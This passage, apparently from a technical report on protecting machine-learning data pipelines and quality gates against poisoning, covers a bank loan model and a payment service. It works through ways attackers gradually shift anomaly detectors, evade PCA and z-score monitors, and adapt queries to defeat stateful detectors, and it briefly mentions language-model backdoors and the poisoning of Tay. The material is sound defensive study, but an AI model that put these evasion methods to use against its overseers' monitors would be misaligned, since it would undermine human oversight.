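To make the detector accept a point four radii from the centre, an attacker has to shift the centre by three radii. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, and so can place each fake point exactly on the edge of the normal region, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts each of these points, which moves the centre by r/n.

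Start with 1,000 past points and assume that no honest data arrive during the attack. With a full history, the centre has moved by

r × (1/1,001 + 1/1,002 + … + 1/N) ≈ r × ln(N/1,000)

when the total number of points reaches N. For a shift of three radii, N has to be about 1,000 × e³ ≈ 20,000, so the attacker must add about 19,000 points. If each new point always has a weight of 1/1,000, they need only 3 × 1,000 = 3,000.

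| Shift of the centre | Points needed with full history | Points needed with fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Nelson and Joseph found the exponential growth in the middle column in 2006. This growth favours defenders, but Kloft and Laskov showed that it depends on a detector that never discards old data points. Such a detector is also slow to follow legitimate changes, since after 20,000 points a new one moves the centre by only 1/20,000 of the distance between them. The operator therefore has to choose between adapting quickly and resisting slow manipulation.

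Industrial plants face this choice when they retrain a detector on operating data, for instance because pumps wear out and demand changes with the seasons. Suppose a waterworks normally runs at a pressure of 5.0 bar, and its detector allows 0.2 bar on either side of the centre. An intruder who controls the pump wants to reach 5.8 bar without an alarm, and keeps the pressure at the upper limit as that limit rises. The first reading of 5.2 bar moves the centre by 0.0002 bar. But with one reading a minute, and a fixed weight of 1/1,000 for each new reading, the detector will accept 5.8 bar after about two days. If the centre were instead the average of the full history, this would take 13 days.

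Comparing several meters wouldn't help here, because the pressure really has risen and they all show the rise. A fixed limit of 5.5 bar would stop the attack partway. The limit is based on the strength of the pipes rather than on past readings, so the intruder can't shift it.

The intruder at the waterworks determines every reading. At a bank or on a busy network, most data come from honest people, and these pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the points, the honest points lie around the original centre, and the detector accepts them all. When the centre has moved by D radii, each new point shifts it on average by

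(r/n) × [ν − (1 − ν)D]

This is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν), and the centre then stops moving. An attacker with 5% of the points can shift it by only about 0.05 radii, however long they continue. With half of the points, they can shift it by one radius. The original centre then lies on the edge of the normal region, so the detector starts to reject many honest points, which no longer pull the centre back. The attacker could then move the centre further, but the operator would see many false alarms.

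Kloft and Laskov studied limits on the attacker's share of the data and on the false alarms an attack may cause. They conclude that such limits can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult. But an operator has to enforce these limits. An attacker who sends data at three in the morning may well supply most of what arrives in that hour, and a detector that keeps only recent data will have discarded the legitimate data from the day before.

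More complicated detectors have the same weakness. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector of traffic floods on a large computer network. Like the SVD filter for training data, it finds a few main patterns, in this case in the previous week's traffic, and raises an alarm when a new measurement doesn't fit them.

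The attacker first sends extra traffic of varying volume along the route they plan to flood. This makes variation on the route look like one of the network's normal patterns, so the detector is less likely to flag the later flood. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on measurements from Abilene, a research network in the United States. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data, and 24% when the attacker had added 10% to the traffic on the affected links for a week.

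A slower version, called "Boiling Frog", worked better. If the attacker increased the volume by 5% each week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of going unnoticed. Traffic would then be only about 16% above its original level, and under the agencies' rule of thumb, such growth would count as drift.

Some common statistical limits adapt even faster, such as the z-score in Meta's GATE, which takes only the past week as its baseline. Suppose a value has risen by the same amount δ every day for more than a week. The mean of the last seven days is then 4δ below today's value and their standard deviation is 2δ, so

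z = 4δ / 2δ = 2

for any δ. A team that raises an alarm at z = 3 would never hear about a steady climb, however steep. The attacker only has to start gently, because on the first day the standard deviation still reflects ordinary fluctuations. GATE's later steps might still reveal the climb, but a simple alarm on z has no such second chance.

Defenders can make the learning harder to influence. Rubinstein and colleagues found that giving the network detector more patterns didn't help. They planned to try robust versions of the method, which limit the effect of extreme measurements, and a year later the group presented a defence in *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). The operator can also compare new data with an old baseline, not just with last week's. In the network example, this would show a rise of 16% instead of 5%. It would also show legitimate growth, so somebody has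 to decide periodically whether the old baseline is still a fair comparison.

### Many similar queries

An attacker who can't see inside a model often has to try many slight variations of an input to find out which changes work. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting this search instead of the finished adversarial input.

The monitor stores each of a user's recent images as 256 numbers. A neural network computes these numbers so that small rotations, shifts and changes of brightness have little effect on them. For every new image, the monitor calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier ones and reports an attack if that average is below a threshold. The operator then deletes the stored images and closes the account.

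Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of harmless images. That rate depends on people submitting unrelated pictures in random order. The monitor would probably flag a higher share of harmless images from a photographer who uploads sixty shots of the same wedding cake.

They measured an attack's cost by the number of detections before it succeeded, since each one costs the attacker an account.

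| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, which estimates how the model reacts to small changes | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES with disguised queries | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Attack through a substitute model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The unmodified attacks in the first two rows set off an alarm about every 51 queries, which is the maximum rate because the monitor needs 50 stored images before it can flag the next one. In the third row, the attacker knew about the monitor and used a neural network to make the queries look different from each other.

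If the service stores queries for 100 hours, an attacker would need more than a year to avoid all 97 detections by waiting. If it stores only each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push out the suspicious ones by sending harmless images, but this would cost about $1,500 at 2019 prices, compared with $20 for an attack on an unprotected service.

Chen and colleagues say their monitor can't detect an attack in which someone trains a similar model, searches for an adversarial image on that model, and submits only the finished image. When the attacker accepted any wrong label, 59% to 74% of such images also misled an unprotected classifier. Training the classifier on adversarial images made for other models reduced this to between 14% and 16%, but raised the classifier's error on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

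The monitor also can't stop an attacker who doesn't care which input the model gets wrong. If a classifier is 92% accurate, this attacker can expect a mistake after about 13 unrelated images. A fraudster with several stolen identities may be in a similar position, because they would accept any loan.

Later monitors compared queries across all accounts, so opening new accounts no longer helped attackers. These monitors also refused suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. One monitor, Blacklight, reduced the success of existing attacks to zero. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) then showed that attackers can defeat Blacklight by adjusting their queries to its reactions. An attacker learns from a refusal that the query was too similar to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues had considered this risk for their own monitor,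 but they expected that an attacker would have to lose thousands of accounts to learn enough.

Feng and colleagues tested four monitors, including the one from 2019 and another that protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. Against each of the three that refuse queries, at least one adjusted attack succeeded 99% of the time or more on every dataset. Existing attacks beat the 2019 monitor with between 2 and 21 accounts on average, far fewer than the hundreds needed in the original tests. This is partly because some of them had an easier task, in which any wrong label counted as a success, but newer attacks also need fewer queries.

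A stricter threshold helped little. When Feng and colleagues tightened Blacklight's threshold, its false alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adjusted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The monitor forced attackers to send more queries, but at the usual prices of online services, the extra queries cost from less than a dollar to about $18.

Defenders can try to make the monitor's reactions less informative. Chen and colleagues suggested waiting some time after a detection before closing the account, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered it. A service could also answer suspicious queries with random labels. Feng and colleagues object that an attacker may recognise random answers by their statistics, and that a harmless user who submits the same picture twice could get a wrong answer. They also tried two other ways of measuring similarity in Blacklight,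 but neither improved security.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023), by the same six researchers, derives upper limits on how many attack queries a broad class of monitors can detect. It also analyses how the trade-off between detection and false alarms affects an attacker's progress. The 2026 detector for series of queries, which withstood its designers' own adaptive test, may do better than the monitors of 2023.

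Nearly all these experiments used images and services that charge a fraction of a cent per query. At the bank, only the online quote calculator might allow so many cheap attempts, and a monitor there would have trouble telling honest customers from attackers. A customer who tries a dozen combinations of amount and term to find an affordable instalment produces much the same series of queries as someone testing the model.

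## How should a gate be built when an attacker is expected?

Besides writing good tests, a team that expects an attacker has to protect the quality gate's baseline and limits, find the few real attacks among its alarms, and decide what happens when the gate fails. Official guidance, most of it voluntary, covers parts of this. The binding rules, in the EU's AI Act, don't apply yet.

### What the law requires and what agencies advise

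The AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems. Such systems include models that assess creditworthiness, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so the requirements would cover the model at Ana's bank. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". It also requires suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and covers the data's origin. Article 10 doesn't mention deliberate manipulation, but the fifth paragraph of *Article 15*, also published by the European Commission, requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead a model.

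Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that regulators can enforce an EU law from the day it becomes applicable, not the day it enters into force. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), both articles become applicable on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that retrains every month and sometimes edits its schema would need legal advice on whether this counts as a significant design change.

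Neither article names a test, an acceptable miss rate or a type of attacker. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, and regulators will presume that a provider who follows them complies with the law. The bank can't tell from that presumption how many poisoned records its gate stops. Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", which may not cover a loan officer with permission to edit the table. Alparslan points out that the context of a tabular foundation model lies between the Act's definitions of training data and input data, and leaves the classification to legal experts.

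The other texts are advice. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy is voluntary and creates no legal duty. They also decline to recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks and mitigations kept by the US non-profit MITRE, has no legal force either. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies published a more detailed joint sheet on AI data security in May 2025. CISA, one of the US agencies behind the sheet, only encourages operators to adopt it in its alert *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*.

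This advice seldom comes with evidence of how well the checks work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend anomaly detection, deduplication and sanitization without giving detection rates, and they call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor". Amazon Web Services' *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* rates the risk of ignoring its advice as high but gives no figures for the benefit of following it.

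The agencies' suggestion to add clean training data to outnumber a small amount of poison looks doubtful. Souly and colleagues found later in 2025 that the success of their backdoors depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even with a hundred times as much clean data.

Another suggestion, to combine several models, has better support, because one version comes with a proof. The bank could divide its 50,000 loans into 250 groups of 200, train a model on each group and let the models vote. If 170 models reject the cousin's application and 80 approve it, the attacker has to change 46 votes to win a majority. Each added record affects only the model whose group it joins, so the attacker needs at least 46 records, whatever they contain. The method loses accuracy, however, because each model has only about 16 defaults among its 200 loans to learn from.

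### Protecting the baseline and the limits

An attacker who can move the baseline can get large changes past the gate in small steps. If the bank compares each batch with the previous month's, its limit of one percentage point allows the share of a loan purpose to rise by 0.9 points every month, or almost 11 points in a year. A baseline fixed for the year would allow a rise of one point in total. The bank can use the recent baseline to find sudden faults and the fixed one to hinder slow poisoning.

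Somebody outside the team that handles the loan data should keep the fixed baseline and the second gate's test loans on a system that the training pipeline can read but not write to. AWS recommends comparing each new model with its predecessors on a consistent test set, which also prevents an attacker from shaping the test by poisoning later batches. The fixed copies will slowly become outdated, though, and replacing them gives the attacker an opportunity. Before each replacement, employees could check a random sample of the new loans against the signed contracts.

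A tabular foundation model can have a fixed context in the same way. Alparslan contrasts this "frozen" context with a "live" one, which the model reads from a table in daily use. With a frozen context, a false row that the loan officer adds today has no effect until the bank next replaces the context, and the bank can check the new version first. Until then, the model also lacks data on recent loans.

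The limits need protection too. If the bank raises its limit from one percentage point to two, an attacker can write 1,000 records in a batch of 50,000, rather than 500, without those records alone setting off the alarm. A dishonest employee could raise the limit by editing one line, or an outsider could provoke false alarms until the engineers raise it themselves.

To hinder both, the bank should require a second person to approve every change to the schema, the thresholds and the gate's program, including changes that software such as PrismaDV proposes. To show the reviewer what a change would do, the bank could rerun a year of old batches and a set of stored test attacks under the new limits. It might find that false alarms drop from five to two, but that an attack with 800 records now passes. An exception for one unusual batch should expire with that batch. Alparslan would also restrict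 who can change the programs that assemble a model's context, because they determine which rows the model reads.

### Checking again after every transformation

Data can change a lot between the gate and the training program. Suppose a web form asks for monthly income, but an engineer has set it to accept €0 to €500,000, the range for annual income. An applicant who enters €45,000 passes. The next program multiplies the figure by twelve, and only a check after this step would reject the resulting €540,000.

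Other checks have to run before a transformation. For example, a test for missing incomes can't detect that an attacker has deleted some if it runs after the pipeline has filled the gaps. The bank therefore needs different tests at different points in the pipeline.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend validating data again whenever new data or user feedback reaches the model, and sanitizing the data before every training run. They also recommend that when a program permanently changes a record, it store the result as a new entry with a note of the change. An investigator can then compare the versions and find the step where a value became false.

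Repeating the check also hinders an intruder who edits a batch after it has passed. A hash comparison is the best tool for this, since repeating statistical tests would add false alarms.

### Signatures and logs

An intruder who can edit a batch may also be able to replace its hash. A digital signature prevents this. The signer computes the hash and uses a private key to turn it into a signature, which anyone can verify with the matching public key. Without the private key, the intruder can't produce a valid signature for the edited batch. The bank must therefore keep the key away from the computer that stores the data, where the intruder might find it.

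The agencies recommend signing the original data and having everyone who later revises them sign the revision. This hinders an outsider who breaks into the database to flip labels. An employee can still change "defaulted" to "repaid", but must sign the false label. Like a hash, a signature doesn't help against details invented by a broker.

For models that read a live context, the log that Alparslan recommends would record the context of each prediction, its source and the state of the program that assembled it. The loan officer could then delete a false row from the table, but not from the log. Alparslan adds that the log may deter people who know about it.

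Storing the whole context each time could take a lot of space. A table of 2,400 rows and 20 columns, at 8 bytes per value, takes up 384 kilobytes. That adds up to only 77 megabytes a day for 200 daily applications, but 384 gigabytes for a million predictions. If the database keeps every old version of its rows, the log only has to record a version number for each prediction. The append-only database that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend would keep these versions, though they concede that teams sometimes have to delete old material.

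### Quarantine and rollback

The agencies also advise against storing suspicious data. This makes sense for the training database, but if the bank deletes the records, it destroys evidence. It can instead keep them in quarantine, a separate store that no training program can read. One odd application from a broker is weak evidence of an attack, but forty in quarantine with the same employer and phone number are a good reason to investigate. Quarantine therefore hinders attackers who spread their records over many batches, as long as someone reviews the quarantined records together.

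Silent deletion can also help an attacker remove honest records. Suppose a cleaning program deletes any two loan records that are nearly identical but have opposite outcomes. Someone with write access could remove an honest record by adding a near-copy with the opposite outcome. If the program quarantines both records instead, an employee can check which is genuine and restore it. The software shouldn't release quarantined records automatically after a few weeks, because the attacker would only have to wait.

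The bank needs a way to recover when poisoned data gets past the gate. AWS recommends keeping old versions of both the data and the models so that a team can return to one that worked. This shortens the time a backdoor stays in use, provided the bank goes back far enough. If the poisoned loans entered the training data in March and someone discovers the backdoor in September, the August model has it too. The bank would have to use February's model, which was not trained on the past six months of data, or remove the poisoned loans and retrain. It should also restore the baseline from before March, since any later one may include the attacker's records as normal data.

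The bank has to find the poisoned examples before it can remove them. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which starts with an attack someone has noticed in daily use and traces it back to the training examples that caused it. The method needs the original examples, so it is of little use to a team that overwrites its data.

Systems that learn continuously may have to be rolled back to an earlier version within hours. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users poisoned it in less than a day, and Microsoft took it offline. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, but it doesn't prescribe a rollback.

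### Ten attacks among a million inputs

Consider a payment service that checks a million payments a day, ten of which are attacks. Its check catches 90% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 2%, which would be a respectable result for many of the detectors described above. The service gets nine true alarms and about 20,000 false ones:

0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.02 × 999,990 ≈ 20,000

Only about one alarm in 2,200 is caused by an attack. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take 1,667 hours, a day's work for more than 200 people. The service's operators are more likely to ignore the alarms, as Meta's engineers did with theirs.

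A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. This means the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless payment that the first flagged than one it passed, and no more likely to miss an attack that the first missed than one it caught. In the table, every check is assumed to have the same error rates.

| When the alarm goes off | Attacks caught out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
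|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the payment | 9.0 | 20,000 | 0.045% |
| At least one of two checks flags it | 9.9 | 39,600 | 0.025% |
| Both of two checks flag it | 8.1 | 400 | 2.0% |
| All of three checks flag it | 7.3 | 8 | 48% |

If the service raises an alarm only when both checks flag a payment, it misses about one more attack a day but avoids 98% of the false alarms. Two people could review the remaining 408 alarms in just over two working days each. The service can also save computing time by running the second check only on payments the first has flagged.

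In practice, the checks' errors are rarely independent. An honest customer who buys a piano while travelling abroad may set off any check that measures how unusual a payment is. If half of the first check's false alarms also set off the second, the service gets 10,000 false alarms a day instead of 400.

An adaptive attacker can also remove the independence between the checks' errors on attacks. Suppose the attacker has copies of both checks and tests variants of a payment on their own computer. Each check catches 90% of the variants, independently of the other, so about one in 100 passes both. The attacker tries about 100 variants and submits one that passes. The errors are independent across all the variants tested, but both checks fail on every variant the attacker submits. A third such check would raise the average search to 1,000 variants, still fewer than the roughly 10,000 that MOEVA,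 one of the attacks on tables described earlier, creates for each record.

Requiring both checks to flag a payment makes the attacker's job easier still, because a variant only has to pass one of them, and about 19 in 100 variants do. A service that expects adaptive attackers might therefore use agreement between the checks to decide which alarms a person sees first, and randomly sample the payments that only one check has flagged.

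Several checks are harder to defeat at once when each relies on a separate source, such as the tax office to confirm an applicant's income. For data collected from the web, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to manipulate many sites. This may be feasible for text, since experiments by Graf and colleagues suggest that automated comments could reach thousands of sites.

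### When the gate is the target

Some attackers want the gate to raise the alarm. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a program that learns to recognise computer worms from suspicious traffic. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Perdisci and colleagues created suspicious traffic with fake regularities to mislead the program and make it unusable.

Ana's bank could have a similar problem. Suppose a gang has found out that the current model approves almost any loan for musical instruments. The next training batch contains enough defaults to correct this, so the gang wants the bank to keep the old model. If one application with an impossible value can block a batch of 50,000 loans, the gang needs to submit only one a month. The bank should therefore quarantine individual records that break a row rule, and block the whole batch only if there are many of them or a batch rule fails.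 If most of the bad records come from one broker, the bank can set aside that broker's loans and train on the rest, provided it has recorded where each loan came from.

Signatures have the same weakness. The agencies advise teams to abort training if the database fails its certificate check. An intruder without the private key can't forge a signature, but may be able to stop the training by changing a single character in the database. The bank can resume quickly only if it has a signed copy elsewhere.

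A gate can help an attacker whether it blocks data when something goes wrong ("fail-closed") or lets the data through ("fail-open").

| What goes wrong | If the gate blocks | If the gate lets data through |
|---|---|---|
| A training batch fails a test | The old model stays in use and slowly gets worse | Poison may influence decisions for months |
| One application looks suspicious | An honest customer may have to wait | The bank may pay out a fraudulent loan |
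| The gate's own program crashes | Anyone who can crash it can stop the system | Anyone who can crash it can switch off the checks |

Let p be the probability that flagged data are manipulated, H the harm if the bank lets manipulated data through, and B the cost of blocking harmless data. Blocking is cheaper on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, which means p > B / (B + H)

Suppose that 4% of sudden changes in a training batch are attacks, that an attack would cost the bank €2 million, and that blocking a harmless batch costs €20,000. Blocking is then worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above about 1%, so the bank should block. For the payment service, suppose that a missed attack costs €500 and that blocking an honest customer costs €2, which makes the threshold 0.4%. With one check, only 0.045% of alarms are attacks, so the service should let flagged payments through and review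 some of them later. If two independent checks have to agree, 2% of alarms are attacks, and blocking becomes worthwhile.

The formula treats p as fixed, but attackers can choose their moment. If the payment service lets everything through on Black Friday because blocking is so expensive then, fraudsters will have a good reason to wait for that day. The cost B also grows when an attacker blocks one batch after another and the model gets older. The bank could require a named person to find the cause after, say, two blocked batches in a row. Referring single applications to an employee avoids the choice only until an attacker sends more than the employees can handle, so the bank should limit how many each broker or account can submit.

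Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a high-risk system robust, but leaves the developer to decide whether the safe reaction is to block data or let it through.

### Testing a gate with attacks made for it

A gate that stops every published attack may still fail against an attack designed for it. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues, who got around 13 published defences against evasion by designing an attack for each.

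To test the gate, the testers start by describing the attacker. At Ana's bank, this might be a broker who can add 400 loans to a batch, knows the schema and wants the model to approve one particular application. The testers first run the attack with the gate switched off, because if it fails without the gate, a failure with the gate switched on doesn't show that the gate works.

Next, the testers add the gate's rules to the attack as constraints and search for the most harmful records that still pass. SAVAGE can do this for realistic data errors. They then run the records through the whole pipeline, including cleaning and retraining, and check what the retrained model does with the target application. Counting the flagged records isn't enough, because the gate may flag 390 of the 400 and the other ten may still do the damage. The testers have to do all this in a separate copy of the pipeline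 so that they don't poison the bank's real model.

An attack can also fail because the search was poor. If the gate rounds incomes to the nearest €1,000, a tiny change in income usually has no effect, so a gradient-based search has no direction to follow. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack designed for this situation, called Obfuscated Gradients, which uses a smooth approximation wherever the real defence gives no useful gradient. Testers can do the same, or use a method that needs only the gate's outputs.

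Tests should also vary what the attacker knows. In one ATLAS case, researchers got past the email filter of the security company Proofpoint by training a model to imitate it and using what they learned to attack the real system. A bank that relies on keeping its thresholds secret could give testers only the gate's past decisions and see how much they can reconstruct.

The results belong in a report that lets somebody else judge them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners would ideally like suppliers of datasets and large models to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work, and customers to review these claims. For the bank's gate, with invented results, such a report might contain the following:

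| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Schema 14, with the limits approved in March |
| The attacker's access and knowledge | Can add 400 of 50,000 loans with correct labels; knows the schema, but not the model |
| The attacker's goal | Approval of one chosen application |
| Success with the gate switched off | 18 of 20 runs |
| Success of a published attack against the gate | 1 of 20 runs |
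| Success of an attack designed for the gate | 11 of 20 runs |
| False alarms at the same limits | 2 of 60 harmless batches |
| Reaction to an alarm | Blocks the batch and keeps the old model |
| Effort | Two outside testers, three weeks |

If the bank had tested its gate against only the published attack, it would have concluded that the gate stops nearly everything. The effort spent looking for a way past the gate matters, because one engineer's failed search in an afternoon is much weaker evidence than three weeks of work by people who had no part in building it. False alarms and successes have to be measured with the gate set to the same limits.

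The number of test runs also matters. If an attack fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures without a success, the upper limit is 1%. These limits apply only to the attack tested, and a better one may succeed every time. The bank should therefore keep every attack that has got past the gate and run it again whenever someone changes the schema, the limits or the model.
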